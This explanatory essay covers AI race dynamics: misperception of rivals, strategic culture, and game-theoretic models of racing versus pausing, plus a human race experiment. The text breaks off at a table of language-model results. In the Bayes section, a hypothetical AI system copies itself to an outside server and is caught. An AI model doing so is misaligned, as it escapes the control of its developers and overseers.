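# How rival AI developers judge the danger of racing, and how they misjudge each other

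## What it means to estimate a rival's view of the danger

In an AI race, companies or governments compete to build more capable AI systems before their rivals do. Many of them are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all human intellectual work. Developers in a hurry may release technology before making it safe, and governments that fear falling behind may come into conflict. Race risk is the harm that racing makes more likely in either of these ways. Developers disagree about how large this risk is. Each also has to guess what the others think, because a developer that thinks a rival is unworried will expect that rival to keep racing whatever happens. Political scientists studied such guesses long before AI, mostly in the context of nuclear weapons, and concluded that people tend to get them wrong in fairly consistent ways.

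In October 2022, the US government sharply restricted exports to China of advanced chips, which developers need to train large AI models, and of the machines for making them. US officials said their target was the Chinese military. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, denied that the country was seeking to decouple from China, and Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, denied that it was trying to stifle China's modernisation. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) compares these statements with outside observers' interpretations of the rules. One analyst thought the Americans wanted to stop China from becoming an economic equal. A semiconductor expert told the New York Times that such rules would have sounded like an act of war five years earlier.

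The text of the rules could not settle who was right. A government that wanted only to slow Chinese weapons work might have written them, and so might one that wanted to hold down the whole Chinese economy, since the same chips serve both ends. A Chinese official deciding how to respond needed to know what the Americans believed, which comes down to four estimates:

1. How likely the rival thinks disaster is if everyone carries on.
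2. What the rival thinks winning is worth, and what it thinks losing would cost.
3. How close the rival thinks the race is.
4. What the rival takes one's own side to intend.

People can agree on some of these and disagree about just one. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) recounts the American debate over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two sides disagreed about how bad losing the race would be. A Soviet observer who heard only the advocates could easily have mistaken their fear of coming second for a wish to dominate.

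Beliefs about how close the race is can also run ahead of the facts. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) put US military spending on AI research at about $5 billion in fiscal 2020, some 0.7% of the defence budget and nowhere near the growth rates by which scholars define an arms race. The worry was that militaries which believed in a race anyway would skimp on testing. The V-22 Osprey aircraft shows what skimping can do: its developers ran 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash killing 19 people. (The pressure there came from schedules and a funding deadline, with no rival in sight, so the case is evidence about hurry more than about racing.)

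One of a rival's four estimates may hint at the others, because people's beliefs tend to line up even where logic does not require it. The political scientist Robert Jervis describes this tendency in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), using the example of Finland in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded a military base. Finns who thought that giving way would be disastrous also thought that the Soviets would back down if Finland stood firm, while those who thought a concession would do little harm expected the Soviets to fight. The harm of giving up a base and the Soviets' willingness to fight for it are largely separate questions, and Jervis suspected that people matched their answers because it made the decision more comfortable. An AI developer who believes that the danger is remote, the prize is enormous and the rival is right behind may have matched its beliefs for the same reason.

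### Belief and evidential standard

Suppose an AI system does something alarming, such as copying itself to an outside server, and its developer catches it. Suppose also that such an incident is three times likelier if the danger from AI is serious than if it is not. One observer started out giving a 5% chance that the danger is serious, another 30%. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by three:

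- 5% is odds of 1 to 19. These become 3 to 19, and 3/22 is about 14%.
- 30% is odds of 3 to 7. These become 9 to 7, and 9/16 is about 56%.

Both observers saw the same event, agreed on its strength as evidence and reasoned correctly, yet the gap between their estimates grew from 25 percentage points to more than 40. The doubter would need a second, independent incident to reach 32%, roughly where the worrier began.

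That is a difference in prior belief. An evidential standard is a separate matter: what a developer or government counts as evidence of a danger, and how much of it that developer or government wants before acting. What counts shows up in the multiplier. Someone who thinks that immature software misbehaves in this way whether or not the danger is serious will multiply the odds by one and learn nothing. How much is enough shows up as a threshold. In the simplest case, where a pause would certainly prevent the disaster, pausing pays once the probability of disaster exceeds the cost of the pause divided by the cost of the disaster. (Real races are messier, because what a pause achieves depends on whether the others pause too.)

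Four imaginary developers, all looking at the same incident, show how these ingredients combine:

| Developer | Belief before | Multiplier | Belief after | Pauses above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 3 | 14% | 10% | Pauses |
| B | 30% | 3 | 56% | 60% | Carries on |
| C | 30% | 1 | 30% | 50% | Carries on |
| D | 5% | 3 | 14% | 50% | Carries on |

B is four times as worried as A, yet B carries on while A pauses. An outsider who judged them by conduct alone would think A was the more worried, and wouldn't know how to persuade B, C and D to pause. One more incident would raise B's estimate of the danger to 79%, past its threshold for pausing, and D would need two more. No number of incidents of this sort will move C, but some other kind of evidence might, and it would be useful to find out which kind.

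Jervis made a similar distinction in discussing what he called subjective security. States differ in how much threat they see and, separately, in how much they will give up for a little more safety. Two governments with identical intelligence about an enemy can therefore arm at very different rates.

### How people misread rivals

Bayes's rule describes an ideal reasoner, whereas Jervis's 1968 article lists fourteen hypotheses about what officials do when they read another state's intentions. The leading one is that they fit incoming information to what they already believe. He drew partly on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed viewers some playing cards with the colours switched, such as red spades. The viewers took longer to recognise these than normal cards, and some at first mistook them for normal ones.

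Jervis did not think it was stupid to fit new evidence to an existing view. Nobody can revise a theory every time an observation seems to contradict it, and most such observations are mistakes. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande saw that a "star" had changed position. Because stars do not move that way, he crossed out the observation. The object was Neptune, which was not discovered until half a century later. On Jervis's account, Winston Churchill was no more open-minded about Hitler than Neville Chamberlain was. Each man interpreted every German move to fit the view he already held, and Churchill's happened to be correct. Still, Jervis thought that officials and scholars err more often by clinging to a view than by dropping it too soon.

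Two of Jervis's other hypotheses apply directly to AI incidents. The first is that people are less likely to change their minds when contradictory evidence comes in small pieces, because they can explain each piece away. Under Bayes's rule, three independent incidents should change an observer's view by the same amount whether they happen in one week or over three years. If Jervis is right, real officials will change their views much less when the incidents are spread out. The second is that people forget to ask whether evidence for their own theory fits competing theories equally well. In 1940 the British and the Norwegians spotted German ships heading towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break out into the Atlantic and treated the sighting as confirmation, but the ships' course fitted the invasion of Norway that followed equally well. In the terms of the worked example, the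 sighting had a multiplier of one, so it gave them no reason to favour either explanation.

Rivals also look more unified and deliberate than they are. Outsiders see the finished policy but not the bargaining, confusion and disobedience behind it. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle their dispute. Each government assumed that its own agents were following orders and treated the behaviour of the other side's agents as a guide to official policy. Outsiders can also mistake the views of their contacts for those of the whole government. In 1918, Allied governments wrongly concluded that Japan was ready to move into Siberia without American consent, partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly to the foreign minister, who belonged to the minority in favour. Someone who knows a rival AI company through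 its chief executive's interviews or its safety team's papers could make the same mistake.

The hypothesis that matters most for racing is that people who are not hiding their intentions assume that others can see those intentions. Jervis describes the result by quoting the historian Herbert Butterfield, who wrote that you feel your own fear of the other party but "cannot enter into the other man's counter-fear". Because you know you mean no harm, his alarm looks like a pretext. In 1907 Thomas Sanderson, a former head of the British Foreign Office, convinced hardly any of his colleagues when he argued that foreigners might see the British Empire as a giant sprawled over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes that nobody could approach without setting off a scream.

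Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival reasons and values as one does oneself, can also lead to too much trust. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper thought Chamberlain could not believe that Hitler was fundamentally different from himself, and so assumed that Hitler wanted peace too. Jervis, however, judged that statesmen more often imagine hostility than overlook it. He added that they might be sensible not to correct for this bias if trusting an enemy would do far more harm than an unnecessary round of arming. If misplaced trust would be harmful enough, even a low probability of hostility can justify arming.

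Jervis called these claims hypotheses and supported them with laboratory findings about individuals and historical episodes he chose himself. He faulted earlier writers for applying psychology to organisations without enough care. The remark about hostility rests on an impression of the record rather than a count of cases. His practical advice is more reliable because it depends only on the weaker claim that such errors are common. He advised officials to write down before events what would count for and against their view of a rival, so that they know when to be surprised, and to give someone the job of proving the unpopular theory. In 1962, several ships with unusually large hatches sailed for Cuba riding high in the water, a sign of bulky but light cargo. Jervis thought that only a person who had set out to show that the Soviets would take great risks was likely to have noticed this and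 thought of missiles.

### Spirals and deterrence

Some races can start even when rivals read each other correctly. Jervis defined a security dilemma as a situation in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but a navy that could do that could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever Britain intended. Jervis also reproduces a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author works through what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concludes that Britain should build, without considering the case in which neither does.

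The security dilemma is milder, according to Jervis, when defending is easier than attacking and when weapons for defence look different from weapons for attack. The second condition is hard to meet with advanced AI, because the same model can serve a hospital or an army. Kot argues that a country's political economy can make this worse. As the Chinese state drew companies and the armed forces closer together, American officials found it harder to tell civilian buyers of chips from military ones, and they moved from screening buyers to restricting the whole country. Kot's thesis relies on a single case, as Kot acknowledges, and its evidence concerns how Americans saw China rather than what Chinese firms did with the chips.

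Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* gives two explanations of how such rivalries turn into wars. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout from an MIT OpenCourseWare course on American foreign policy, lists the steps in each.

In the spiral model, conflict starts when one side threatens or penalises the other, expecting better behaviour. The target becomes frightened or offended and acts more aggressively. The first side concludes that the penalty was too mild and increases it. Two sides with only minor differences can end up at war this way, and the model's remedy is conciliation.

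In the deterrence model, trouble starts when one side makes a concession, expecting better behaviour in return. The other side concludes that its threats worked and asks for more. When the first side finally decides to stand firm, the other no longer believes it and goes too far. The model's remedy is to stand firm from the start.

The policy that follows from each model causes war if the other model is correct. Events often don't show which model applies. If a government cuts off a rival's supply of chips and the rival doubles its spending on AI, a believer in the spiral model will think the cut-off frightened the rival. A believer in deterrence will think the rival was ambitious all along and wish the cut-off had come sooner. If the government had held back and the rival had doubled its spending anyway, the believer in deterrence would blame the restraint, and the believer in spirals could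 still point to some older threat. Jervis thought that the spiral and deterrence camps of the 1960s disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted, and did not really differ in their general theory of international politics, their values or their methods.

The choice between firmness and conciliation depends heavily on whether the rival is content with the status quo or wants to overturn it. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, says a contented opponent will probably accept a compromise, while an aggressive one will see a lack of resolve and push harder. MIT OpenCourseWare adds that some aggressors do not know they are aggressors. A rival that sincerely thinks its claims are just will not read a concession as weakness and may react to firmness as if it were an unprovoked attack, so conciliation can be safer even when the rival's claims are unjust. Conceding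 is riskier, however, when the concession makes the rival better able to take more. Access to computing power would plausibly do this, so a believer in deterrence has a respectable argument for chip controls even if the rival's present aims are modest.

Writers define "spiral" and "security dilemma" in slightly different ways. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use "spiral" only for conflicts driven by misperception, and "security dilemma" for those in which both sides may see each other accurately and still compete. This narrower usage is useful for AI because better information about a rival could end a spiral but might not ease a security dilemma.

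### Strategic culture

Jervis's hypotheses apply to anyone, but other scholars thought that analysts were missing something particular to each country. Strategic culture means the lasting beliefs and habits about force, security and risk that a state's decision makers share. The term goes back to Snyder (1977), *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. American planners had worked out doctrines of limited nuclear war, in which both sides would limit their choice of targets and weapons even after the fighting began. Snyder argued that these doctrines conflicted with deep-rooted Soviet beliefs, so Soviet leaders might not observe such limits. He acknowledged that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that even deep beliefs can change, and that in a real crisis the pressures of the moment might matter as much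 as doctrine.

Booth (1979), in *Strategy and Ethnocentrism*, directed the criticism at strategists themselves. Ethnocentrism usually means feeling that one's own group is the centre of things and better than others. Booth was at least as interested in people's habit of projecting their own way of thinking onto others, also called mirror-imaging. Strategists had built their theories around a rational Strategic Man with no nationality, and Booth thought they had hardly noticed how little they knew about actual enemies. He accepted that generalising about national character is risky, and allowed it only for describing tendencies, never as the sole cause of an event. He added that even mistaken beliefs about national character matter, because people act on them.

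The obvious objection is that culture can explain anything. Whether the Soviets build missiles or sign a treaty, the choice can be attributed to their culture. Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who studied Chinese strategy, raised this objection in the 1990s against the first scholars of strategic culture, above all the strategist Colin Gray. Gray's definition of strategic culture included behaviour as well as ideas, so Johnston argued that no behaviour could count against a claim about culture. Geography, technology and ideology were also included, although each might be a competing explanation.

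Johnston's alternative was to narrow the concept enough to test it. In *Caveat Emptor*, a set of lecture slides, Johnston (2023) bases the concept on three things that decision makers take for granted: how frequent conflict is, how far one side's gain is the other's loss, and how well violence works. A group that rates all three high should rank its options differently from a group that rates them low. The analyst can then check whether the ranking predicts the state's behavior better than other explanations would, such as domestic opposition, a leader's personality or the adversary's most recent actions.

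Gray (1999), in *Strategic culture as context*, replied that the test rests on a misunderstanding of strategic culture. Everyone who carries out strategy grew up in some culture, so there is no culture-free behaviour to compare against. Gray wrote that "Germans cannot help but be Germans", even when they are fighting in a way they would not have chosen. For him, culture is the context that gives conduct its meaning. His best example is Britain, a naval power by habit, which put an enormous army on the European continent in the First World War. Culture explains why that role felt so alien to the British, but not why they took it on. Gray admitted that his and others' early work had sometimes been careless about causes and perilously close to circular.

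Stuart Poore saw that Gray had conceded more than he intended with the British example. If culture did not explain the choice, something else did, and then one may ask how much each contributed, which is Johnston's question. Poore reports in *What is the context?* (2003) that Johnston made this point in his own reply. Poore nevertheless sided mostly with Gray. He wanted Gray to argue more consistently that culture gives meaning to everything, including geography and weapons, and to accept the circularity that results. He also doubted that Johnston could test a culture, because that requires defining its essence and then measuring it, and Poore did not see how this could be done. Gray and Johnston disagreed less than their tone suggests. In *Strategic cultures revisited* (1999), Johnston wrote that they agreed on a great deal, including that strategic cultures are critical to explaining how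 groups think and act about force.

Johnston has the stronger argument for anyone who has to estimate a rival's view of a danger. An account that fits whatever the rival does has a multiplier of one, so no observation can improve it. Gray replied that scholars should use cultural knowledge to interpret conduct, without promising to predict it. That fairly describes a historian's work, but a planner who acts on an interpretation is predicting what the rival will do next.

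The other standing objection is that culture becomes a polite word for stereotype. Gray replied that some stereotyping is unavoidable and some is accurate. Many American soldiers entered the Second World War expecting the German army to be rigid, while British soldiers correctly expected it to be tactically flexible. But this difference came more from the British having fought that army in two wars than from any theory of German culture.

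Johnston takes the objection more seriously. He thinks studying strategic culture helps analysts avoid mirror-imaging but can lead them into the opposite mistake, "maximum difference imaging", which is assuming that a rival must think in a wholly foreign way. He considers the United States and China especially prone to it. Americans credit the Chinese with a gift for deception and very long-term planning, which they trace to the board game Go. The Chinese stereotype is that Americans seek hegemony while the Chinese are peaceful by nature. Johnston advises analysts to remember that a country may hold several strategic cultures at once, that the dominant one can change, and that it may resemble their own. He would also drop national labels and speak of the strategic culture of particular decision makers at a particular time. In China he finds militarists who see conflict everywhere, people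 with a more ordinary outlook who weigh national interests, and liberals who expect trade and institutions to keep the peace. Officials from these groups would probably interpret an American chip embargo differently.

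## How a race changes when the developers disagree about the danger

A developer's misjudgment of its rival matters only when the developer's best move depends on what the rival does. If it would race no matter what the rival did, or pause no matter what, a more accurate judgment would not change its choice. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when one developer's best move depends on the other's.

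Suppose two AI developers must each decide whether to race or pause, and neither sees the other's decision first.

- A developer that wins safely gets 1, and one that comes second gets 0.
- If both pause, they get 0.5 each.
- A disaster gives both of them −2, whoever causes it.
- Each developer that races has a probability p of causing a disaster, independently of the other. If both race and avoid disaster, they are equally likely to win.

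A developer that races alone wins unless it causes a disaster. The table shows what one developer can expect on average, first as a formula and then at three levels of danger.

| What happens | Average payoff | p = 5% | p = 18% | p = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 1 − 3p | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| It pauses, the rival races | −2p | −0.10 | −0.36 | −0.50 |
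| Both race | 2.5(1 − p)² − 2 | 0.26 | −0.32 | −0.59 |

In the last formula, both racers avoid disaster with probability (1 − p)², in which case each expects 0.5. Otherwise, each gets −2.

If the rival pauses, racing brings 1 − 3p and pausing brings 0.5, so racing is better when p is below 1/6, or 16.7%. If the rival races, racing is better when 2.5(1 − p)² − 2 is greater than −2p. This simplifies to (1 − 5p)(1 − p) > 0, which holds when p is below 20%.

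Below 16.7%, each developer does best by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would prefer that neither raced. At 5%, for example, each gets 0.26 if both race and 0.5 if both pause. Above 20%, each does best by pausing, whatever the other does. Between 16.7% and 20%, each does best by matching the other. This is an assurance game, in which each would pause if it were confident that the other would.

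The thresholds depend on how bad a disaster would be. If a disaster is D times as bad as winning is good, instead of twice as bad, they become 1/(2D + 2) and 1/(2D + 1). If D is 10, they fall to 4.5% and 4.8%. Two developers could therefore agree that p is 10% and still act in opposite ways, if one sets D at 2 and the other at 10.

### Two ways to end up racing

Suppose both developers put p at 18%, but each thinks the other puts it at 5%. A developer that put p at 5% would race whatever its rival did, so each expects the other to race. Against a racing rival, racing has an expected payoff of −0.32 and pausing −0.36, so both race. A shared pause would have brought each of them 0.5. They end up in a race that neither wanted because each reasoned correctly from a false belief about the other.

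Now suppose one developer puts p at 18% and the other actually puts it at 5%. The unworried developer races because its estimate makes racing the better choice, and the worried one races because it correctly expects this. To an outsider the race looks the same as before, but here the developers would still race even if they told each other exactly what they believe. The unworried developer would join a pause only if evidence raised its estimate above 16.7% or someone changed the payoffs. A penalty for racing of a little over 0.35, the gap between 0.85 and 0.5, would be enough.

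Even in the first case, correct information may not prevent a race if only one developer has it. Suppose developer A learns that B is as worried as A is, while B still thinks A is unworried. B will race, so A should race too. If A overlooks B's mistake and pauses, A gets −0.36. To avoid the race, each developer has to know what the other believes, know that the other knows what it believes, and so on, which game theorists call common knowledge. A secret intelligence report cannot create common knowledge, but a public commitment or a joint inspection might.

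Even with common knowledge, a pause at 18% is only one of two stable outcomes, because each developer would still race if it expected the other to. If the rival will pause with probability q, pausing has an expected payoff of 0.5q − 0.36(1 − q), and racing has one of 0.46q − 0.319(1 − q). Pausing is better when q is above about 51%.

At 18%, a developer that pauses while its rival races loses only 0.04, getting −0.36 instead of the −0.32 it would get by racing too, whereas mutual distrust leaves each developer 0.82 worse off than mutual trust would. But these figures assume that coming second is worth 0. A developer that expects a victorious rival to dominate it might value second place at −1, and would then pause only if it thought the rival at least 93% likely to pause too. Two developers who agree entirely about the technology can therefore need very different levels of confidence in each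 other before they pause.

### Whether a second racer adds danger

The width of the range from 16.7% to 20% depends on the assumption that each racer brings its own separate chance of disaster. Under that assumption, the range is so narrow that developers might seem to have little need to know what their rivals believe. If each racer's chance is 18%, a second racer raises the total to 33%, which gives a worried developer some reason to stay out even when its rival is racing.

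Suppose instead that the danger lies in the technology, so that one developer racing creates the full risk of disaster and a second adds nothing to it. Racing together is then worth 0.5(1 − p) − 2p to each developer, and pausing while the rival races is still worth −2p. If the rival races, racing is better at any p below 100%, so the 20% threshold disappears. Every developer that puts the danger above 16.7% is now in an assurance game, and a wrong guess about the rival can start a race however much both fear disaster. At 18%, a developer would pause only if it thought the rival at least 91% likely to pause.

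In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) make an assumption of this kind. Two countries each choose between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives A and the other receives B. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates still has a probability x, below one half, of being the one to develop AGI. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which is no larger if both accelerate.

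Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, for an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the value of winning and B the value of losing. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c, the expected cost of accelerating, but mutual caution becomes stable if c is larger. The 16.7% threshold is the special case in which a lone racer always wins (x = 0), A is 1, B is 0, and c is 3p, where p is the chance of a disaster that turns a win worth 1 into −2.

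Mutual acceleration stays stable in both cases, however large c is, because a country whose rival is accelerating incurs c whatever it does. Fear of the technology therefore cannot end the race by itself. Each country also needs reason to think the other will hold back, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so strongly.

Another version of the game has many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them and end it. Until then, the countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. If they must fix their strategies at the start, caution is easier to sustain when AGI looks distant, because those returns have longer to accumulate. Suppose accelerating alone would bring a net gain of 0.2 from AGI. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, ordinary returns from caution must exceed those from acceleration by 0.2 a round to prevent a race. If the chance is 5%, a difference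 of about 0.01 is enough. Two governments with identical fears may therefore behave differently because one thinks AGI is closer. But caution prevents a race in this version only if it brings higher ordinary returns than acceleration, and a company that earns its revenue from each new model may doubt that it does.

All the countries in these games have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it. Abraham and colleagues say that the United States and China would have reason to cooperate if they came to agree that the risks exceed the benefits of being first. They leave to later work the case where the two countries disagree about the danger. An example is a race between a developer that puts the danger at 18% and one that puts it at 5%. Agreeing about the danger would end that race, but judging each other accurately would not.

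### Leaders and laggards

Rivals are seldom level, and being ahead changes a developer's options. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states with unequal chances of reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. In this model, a state that pauses makes the technology completely safe. If a state that races wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. A safe win is worth 1, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. The stable choices depend on C, the leader's advantage, how much winning matters and how much luck affects the result.

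The authors sort the possibilities into four "worlds":

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Preemption:** both race.
- **Trust:** a shared pause and a shared race are both stable, as in an assurance game.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Their formulas can be applied to two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest where luck plays a small part. The states race if C is below about 1.6, pause if it is above about 8.9, and need to trust each other if it is in between. If the measure of uncertainty in the formulas doubles, those thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Racing against a state that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% at the lower uncertainty but only to 68% at the higher, so cutting corners helps less.

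Subversion can happen only when one state is ahead of the other. Let C be how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good winning would be. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, it pauses whatever the laggard does once C is above about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6. At a C of 2, then, only the leader pauses, even though both states agree that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning is good. The leader would be mistaken to take the laggard's racing as proof of indifference to the danger, because the laggard may be just as worried and have a better reason to gamble.

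Roussel and colleagues argue that states' perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would make a pause more plausible. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt in training the largest models, which drew more than 30,000 signatures; a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans saw a threat to humanity; and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed in 2023. This evidence shows concern among researchers, the public and diplomats, but the model depends on something harder to find out: how much worse a head of government thinks a loss of control would be than losing to the rival. They also treat C as a fact about the world that is the same for both states. They suggest that later models let each state hold its own belief about C, and expect that its knowledge of the other's belief would then affect whether a pause made sense.

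### Trust and transparency

Monitoring can make things worse in some circumstances, even though it seems like the obvious remedy for distrust. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop, which they can do only once. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as the more advanced firm keeps going, both risk a disaster that would permanently end all profits. Both know how large this risk is, so they don't disagree about the danger.

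Suppose first that each firm sees at once when the other stops, and that each knows the other is rational. Both will then stop by the point where the risk of continuing alone outweighs the gain. For example, if a firm's rival has stopped at the same stage of development, and another year of work would raise the firm's profits by 5% but carry a 6% chance of disaster, the firm should stop too. Because both firms know this, neither has to fear that the other will continue alone past that point.

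A firm that stops racing falls behind and remains exposed to disaster until its rival notices. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes one of the stable outcomes. In the paper's numerical example, the average delay has to be longer than 15 periods for this to happen, while disaster arrives after an average of one period of racing. Even very poor monitoring is therefore enough to rule out endless racing between two firms that are sure of each other's rationality.

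The picture changes when each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh find three zones:

- With low trust, no firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- With medium trust, rational firms may all stop at once on a known date, or they may all race for ever.
- With high trust, a firm is willing to stop first. Two rational firms may still race for ever, but the upper limit on the probability of this falls by three quarters each time the odds that a rival is rational double.

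Faster news of whether a rival has stopped helps when one firm stops first, because that firm wants its rival to find out quickly and follow. It hurts when both are supposed to stop on the same date. Each is then tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Faster news shortens that wait and leaves a firm with less to lose by it, so more firms keep going and the agreement collapses.

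In the numerical example, firms that see about an 8% chance that their rival is rational can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average to arrive. With delays between 2.3 and 0.6 periods, they always race to disaster. Below 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Better monitoring can cause this harm only when firms put the chance of a rational rival between roughly 7% and 12%. That range comes from one set of assumptions, including an extremely dangerous technology, and can't be assumed to hold for real AI companies. More generally, a partial improvement in monitoring could undermine an agreement to stop on a given date, unless the improvement is large enough that one firm will stop first.

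"Trust" here means the odds that the rival is rational. But a rational developer that thinks the danger is small would also race whatever happened, so its rival could not tell it apart from the irrational type, which never stops. If low trust also covers the belief that the rival sees little danger, the low-trust zone resembles the failure in which each developer wrongly thinks the other is unworried. Evidence could still change an unworried developer's mind, though, while it could not sway Fudenberg and Koh's irrational type.

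### Knowing how far a rival has got

Earlier work on AI races studied a different kind of information, about how capable the rival is. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), the philosophers Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman modeled teams of different ability choosing how much effort to put into safety. The team with the most ability left after this effort wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on its safety level. They found that when the teams are hostile enough, the danger rises as the teams learn more about their own ability and each other's.

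Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, trace this result to an extreme assumption in the 2016 model, that the slightest lead guarantees victory. Under that assumption, two teams that discover they are nearly level each have a strong reason to give up a little safety to edge ahead. Their own model adds luck, so that a small lead brings only a small advantage. Learning about each other's capabilities then leads rivals to relax if they are far apart and to cut corners if they are close. As luck matters more, the first effect increasingly outweighs the second, and public knowledge of capabilities often becomes safer than secrecy.

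The race becomes more dangerous when the model also lets the losing team's carelessness contribute to a disaster, partly because teams that are behind take more risks and partly because each team can rely on the other's safety work instead of doing its own.

The wartime project to build the first atomic bomb shows that people can still believe they are in a race after it has ended. Emery and colleagues attribute part of the project's haste to American uncertainty about German progress. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who wrote that people on the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

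### More racers, and what the games assume

An agreement among more than two developers has to satisfy whichever of them is least worried. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this problem the "unilateralist's curse" and warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. If each of five developers independently had a 10% chance of judging the danger too small to justify stopping, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them would judge it that way.

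Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, spreading the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and makes disaster more likely if AGI arrives. They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Two developers who race at 18% and expect −0.32 are in a similar position. A company's decision to race is therefore weak evidence that it expects racing to turn out well.

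Nobody has measured most of the numbers in these models. Roussel and colleagues based their 15% on surveys of AI researchers, and the values of winning, losing and disaster are assumptions. With different values, the same developers face an assurance game instead of a prisoner's dilemma. A politician who calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is therefore making a claim about what the rival values and fears, and needs evidence for it.

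The models also treat each country or company as a single decision-maker, usually with two options. Real developers can test for longer, slow down in one area or share safety research while competing in others. Other models add safety warnings that a developer may not believe, or the option of sabotaging a rival's project. Above all, the players start with beliefs about each other, whereas a real developer has to work out what its rival believes.

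### People in an artificial race

Experiments can at least test whether people respond to these incentives as the theory expects. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one rival. Each round, players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever led at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

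The leader could also lose everything. The chance of this was a maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the leader had chosen Unsafe, so a leader who chose Unsafe half the time faced half the maximum. Players who finished behind did not face this risk. Everyone knew the maximum and could see the rival's previous choice, points, position and accumulated risk.

The researchers had announced in advance that they expected more Safe choices at 90% than at 60%. They found no difference. Nor did players' appetite for risk, which a separate choice among gambles measured, predict how often they chose Unsafe. The researchers added the 10% condition later, and there players did choose Unsafe more often than at the higher levels, by a small to moderate amount. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the regression results and the reported effect sizes point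 this way.)

Players' indifference between the 60% and 90% levels makes some sense, because they could get most of the benefit of racing without coming near the maximum risk. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize, and even at the 90% level it carried only a 10% risk of losing everything.

After getting the null results, Fernández Domingos and Han examined how players' choices depended on the course of the race. The rival's last move was the most robust predictor. When the players were level and both had otherwise been choosing Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by more than 80%. They also concluded that falling behind made players more likely to choose Unsafe, that being ahead made them less likely to, and that a player's position mattered more than the level of risk.

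The evidence for the part about falling behind is thin. In one full analysis, each step ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter if both players had just chosen Safe, a result that chance would produce 4.8% of the time. In a second full analysis, which left out the player's first move, that probability was 11.3%, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard. For players who had themselves just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggested that being further ahead raised the odds of choosing it again. The game's rules may also explain some of the pattern, because a player who expects to finish behind can choose Unsafe at no risk.

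The finding about the rival's last move is stronger, and it fits an assurance game, in which people match what they expect the other side to do. But it is only a correlation, because both players' choices depend on everything that happened earlier. Only the player who took a risk faced the danger, and the players knew exactly how large it was, so the experiment cannot test what people do when a rival's carelessness may ruin them both, or when they have to guess how worried the rival is.

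### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, several of them small and cheap, and compared 60 records of play from each with those of the human players. They looked at the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
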